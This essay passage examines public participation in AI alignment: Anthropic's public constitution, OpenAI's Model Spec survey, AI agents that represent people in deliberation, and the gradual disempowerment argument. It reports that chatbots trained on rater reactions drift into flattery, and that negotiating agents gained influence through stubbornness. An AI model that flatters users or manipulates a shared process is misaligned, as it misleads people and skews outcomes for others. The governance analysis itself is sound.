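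Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The first showed less social bias, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the public model's equal or better performance as evidence that more democratic alignment is feasible. This performance is good evidence that public input needn't make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the public gained power, because Anthropic remained free to ignore the result.

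Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company therefore decided which of the participants' principles would change a deployed model.

OpenAI funded similar experiments through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that public opinion shifted often, the selection of participants was biased, and opinions on polarising issues were hard to combine. It concludes that major developers have explored such methods but have not meaningfully adopted them.

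### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI then ran a further exercise, which it described in *Collective alignment* (August 2025).

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. Participants could write their own criteria for a good reply, but OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the replies. It didn't ask participants to review the Model Spec.

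OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Spec, then compared its rankings with the participants'. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the model had also learned from human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably affected how the model read the Spec. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

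OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether the wording brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals by hand. The researcher caught things the model missed, for example that participants would want an assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but working by hand doesn't scale to many more people.

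The company looked for preferences that participants shared. This leaves open what to do when participants disagree, which is the problem aggregation rules exist to solve.

The proposals then went to internal reviewers, who adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It rejected more tailored political content, despite substantial support from participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision.

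The refusal may well have been right. Someone who ranks four replies to one prompt has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a million personalised messages. But the same reviewers who knew about such risks decided which risks outweighed the public's preferences. OpenAI also says that proposals affecting rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy are less likely to succeed, and that it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. Participants had a form of decision power because they could make a change more likely, but only within limits the company set.

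### Who can change the current documents

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from many departments approves the final text. Common reasons for revising it include public feedback, problems that staff discover, changes in company policy, and new products. People outside the company do not vote on the revisions.

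Even if participants persuaded OpenAI to add a rule to the Spec, training might not make the model follow it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The earlier version was a list of principles, while the new one mostly explains how Claude should act and why, with firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Anthropic's staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and the company can revise it. Collective Constitutional AI had shown that Anthropic could build a model from principles that the public proposed and voted on, but the company didn't put the new constitution to a public vote.

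Both companies at least publish a text that others can criticise. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* listed no detailed specification for the main models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

### AI agents as representatives

Few people have time to take part in every decision about AI. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. An agent interviewed a person and then argued for that person's views in a discussion with other agents.

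The study included 746 people, recruited to resemble the US population in age, gender, race and political affiliation. They divided budgets among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Everyone tried three processes in random order and rated their satisfaction with each out of ten.

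| Process | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person debated with four agents that played other people | 7.6 |
| Agent representative | An agent interviewed the person, then took their place in the debate | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, using four simulated interviews as well | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that representing each participant with an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a separate satisfaction questionnaire, and on the ratings in the table, agents closed a little over half the gap. Many participants felt that their agents had represented them accurately, but one wrote that theirs had been "steamrolled".

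People can like a process that gives them little power, so the researchers studied influence separately. They ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, randomly varied the agents' instructions, and measured how close each final budget was to what each simulated person wanted. A budget can match a person's wishes without that person having influenced it, but because the instructions were assigned at random, differences in closeness show which instructions gave a person more influence.

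Simulated people gained influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Honest numbers worked better than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 did better than agents on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large did worse.

Two residents with the same views could therefore have unequal influence because one had a better model or knew to ask for a stubborn agent. Eighty percent of the human participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. The city could give everyone the same model and the same number of words. Anthis and colleagues suggest similar limits on speaking but haven't tested them.

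The experiment also shows that the form of the question can affect how much disagreement appears. At first, the researchers asked agents to write policies in ordinary language, and the agents agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. To study real disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. An organiser who wanted the appearance of consensus could instead ask for a vague statement.

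### From consultation to binding control

All these exercises leave the final decision with the organiser. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a scale, called the Democracy Levels framework, for how much power over a decision has moved from a single authority to a democratic process. The process could be an election, a citizens' assembly or an organised public dialogue. In the city's case, the scale might run as follows:

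| Public role | How the city sets its late-application rule |
|---|---|
| None | Officials choose the rule |
| Consultation | Officials ask residents, then choose |
| Binding decision | Officials must adopt the rule that wins |
| Control of the process | Residents can also call a new vote and change how it works |

The last step matters because a binding vote gives residents little power if officials alone decide when to hold one. Lena, who changed her mind after the survey, could then have to wait years for a chance to say so. At the upper levels of the framework, democratic processes also control when and how to reopen the rules, through checks and balances.

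The framework assesses the quality of a process separately from how much power it has. For example, a binding vote among ten of a mayor's friends would take power from the mayor but give little of it to the public. The framework also includes a tool for deciding how much democracy suits a particular decision, so a higher level isn't always better.

By this standard, OpenAI's survey and Collective Constitutional AI were consultations. *Democratic AI is Possible* describes a possible stronger arrangement, in which a public process repeatedly feeds into a model specification, with a democratic body overseeing it. That body would have authority that OpenAI's internal reviewers now hold.

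### Open rules and informed preferences

Even a consultation can make power easier to challenge if its rules are public. Suppose the city announces that it asked a hundred residents, left option B off the ballot and took a majority vote. A resident who objects knows what to complain about. If the city had instead trained a reward model on unpublished comparisons, that resident might not know that B had been an option.

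*Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes this argument for written constitutions, which the public can understand and debate more easily than the choices of anonymous raters. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further by treating alignment as a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. He argues that because developers, users and other affected people want different things, institutions have to keep managing the conflict, and affected communities need ways to contest decisions.

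Publication alone doesn't provide those ways. It gives the resident who complains about the missing option an argument, but the resident has power only if someone, such as a court or an elected council, has to respond.

Advocates of deliberative democracy have a deeper objection to aggregation. They hold that a legitimate decision requires people to exchange reasons first, because people's initial preferences may rest on mistakes or on a narrow view of the problem. OpenAI notes, for example, that participants in its survey judged sexual content without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. Bachmann and colleagues also expect that collective control of AI will usually need deliberation, because most of the people affected aren't experts.

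Discussion can also remove some problems that aggregation rules handle poorly. The majority cycle in the city arose because 35 residents didn't want officials judging people's excuses. If officials explained that a hospital letter would be enough and no one would judge the applicant's character, those residents might rank B above A again. The cycle would then disappear, and B would win both its pairwise votes.

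But a discussion needs an organiser, who chooses the experts, writes the briefing papers and decides who speaks. Anthis and colleagues note a long-standing criticism that inequalities of status and information carry over into deliberation and favour some speakers. In their own experiment, people changed their budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent represented them. The difference is small, and a change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement, especially when the other debaters are simulated. Deliberation is still a better basis for a decision than a quick ranking when the issue is unfamiliar, but residents need to be able to challenge the organiser's choices too.

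### Values that majorities should not settle

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject aggregated preferences as the main target for alignment, however well people have deliberated. They point out that about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A model that matched this population would express that view about three times in ten. In some countries a majority holds it, so majority voting there would endorse it.

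Kazeev and Phan also argue that people's reactions to a chatbot are a poor guide to what they want from it. People say they want accurate and honest answers but reward replies that agree with them, so training on those reactions produces flattery. Kazeev and Phan therefore propose minimum requirements that no preference can override. The system should aim for competence, meaning it solves the user's actual problem, while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. If no answer meets these conditions, it should refuse.

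Above the floor, they leave much room for pluralism. A model should adapt its language and customs to the user and present the range of reasonable views where people weigh legitimate values differently, such as economic growth against conservation. The city's choice among its three rules probably belongs here, as long as all three are legal. But once the city has adopted B, the assistant must tell applicants about B to be accurate. A matched model that still said "accept all" 40% of the time would violate the floor, however well it represented residents.

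One could reply that a democratically chosen standard has a legitimacy that the researchers' own list lacks. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a fair procedure doesn't guarantee a good result. They add that in practice, the "human preferences" used in training are those of whichever raters a company could afford to hire.

Both points are sound, but neither settles who should define the floor. Kazeev and Phan answer the charge that the floor reflects one culture by arguing that each part has an external test: facts for accuracy, results for competence, the model's own confidence for honesty, and the consistent application of rules for lawfulness. This is convincing for accuracy but less so for competence, because someone has to choose which results count when goals conflict, and Kazeev and Phan concede that this choice is a matter of values. Requiring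 lawfulness gives power to whoever writes the law. They acknowledge that where a government requires false statements, no answer satisfies the floor, and a developer has to obey or leave the market.

Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They see no need for a new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern it in practice. This arrangement would leave much power with the people who design the benchmarks. A city that excludes some options to protect minorities has the same problem, and can reduce it by letting a court or other independent body review the exclusions.

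### Many authorities instead of one

Another response is to avoid a single collective decision. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses data on people's preferences about chatbots, argues that companies exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define truth and proper behaviour for a global audience. It calls for regulation and public participation, and suggests that developers could also adapt answers to different users.

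In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) question whether a society needs shared values. They think societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts between people who want different things, and they warn that aiming for alignment may lead one group to impose its values on others. Standards of appropriateness also vary with the setting. The moderators of a comedy forum and a technical support forum apply different standards, and neither has to persuade the other.

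On this view, the benefits office, the library and each school in the city could set rules for their own assistants. The people who use a service would have more influence than they would in a citywide vote, and a bad decision would do less damage. Other offices could copy whatever worked.

Separate authorities suit questions whose effects stay within each authority. They don't help the 40 residents who favour A, because the benefits office still needs one rule and may be the only place they can apply. An adviser who adapts to each user could tell them what they want to hear, but couldn't get their applications accepted. If every office buys its assistant from the same developer, that developer still makes many of the important choices. Local control works better as a complement to public control of the shared model than as a replacement for it.

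### Influence beyond a system's answers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could control every answer an AI system gives and still lose influence over the institutions around it. They say economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can put pressure on institutions by withdrawing their labour or cooperation, as well as by voting.

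If AI systems gradually take over this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them. This can happen without any system disobeying its instructions, because each company or agency can replace people for ordinary competitive reasons, and those that hold back may lose out. When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence the law.

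This argument is about a possible future, and its pessimism depends on how far AI replaces people and whether governments react in time. But it exposes a gap in any scheme that covers only a model's outputs. Suppose residents have a binding vote on how the assistant treats late applications, while the city automates the rest of the benefits office. The office loses the staff who used to warn councillors about hardship or threaten to strike over cuts, and the council then halves the benefit. The assistant still applies the residents' rule on late applications, but the residents have lost most of their influence over the benefit itself.

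To be protected against this, residents would also need power over the decisions at the top of the city's list, including whether to automate the office, what the system may decide without a person, and whether the city can still switch it off. Being able to switch it off depends partly on keeping staff who can process applications by hand. If the city dismisses them all, a vote to abandon the system may come too late.
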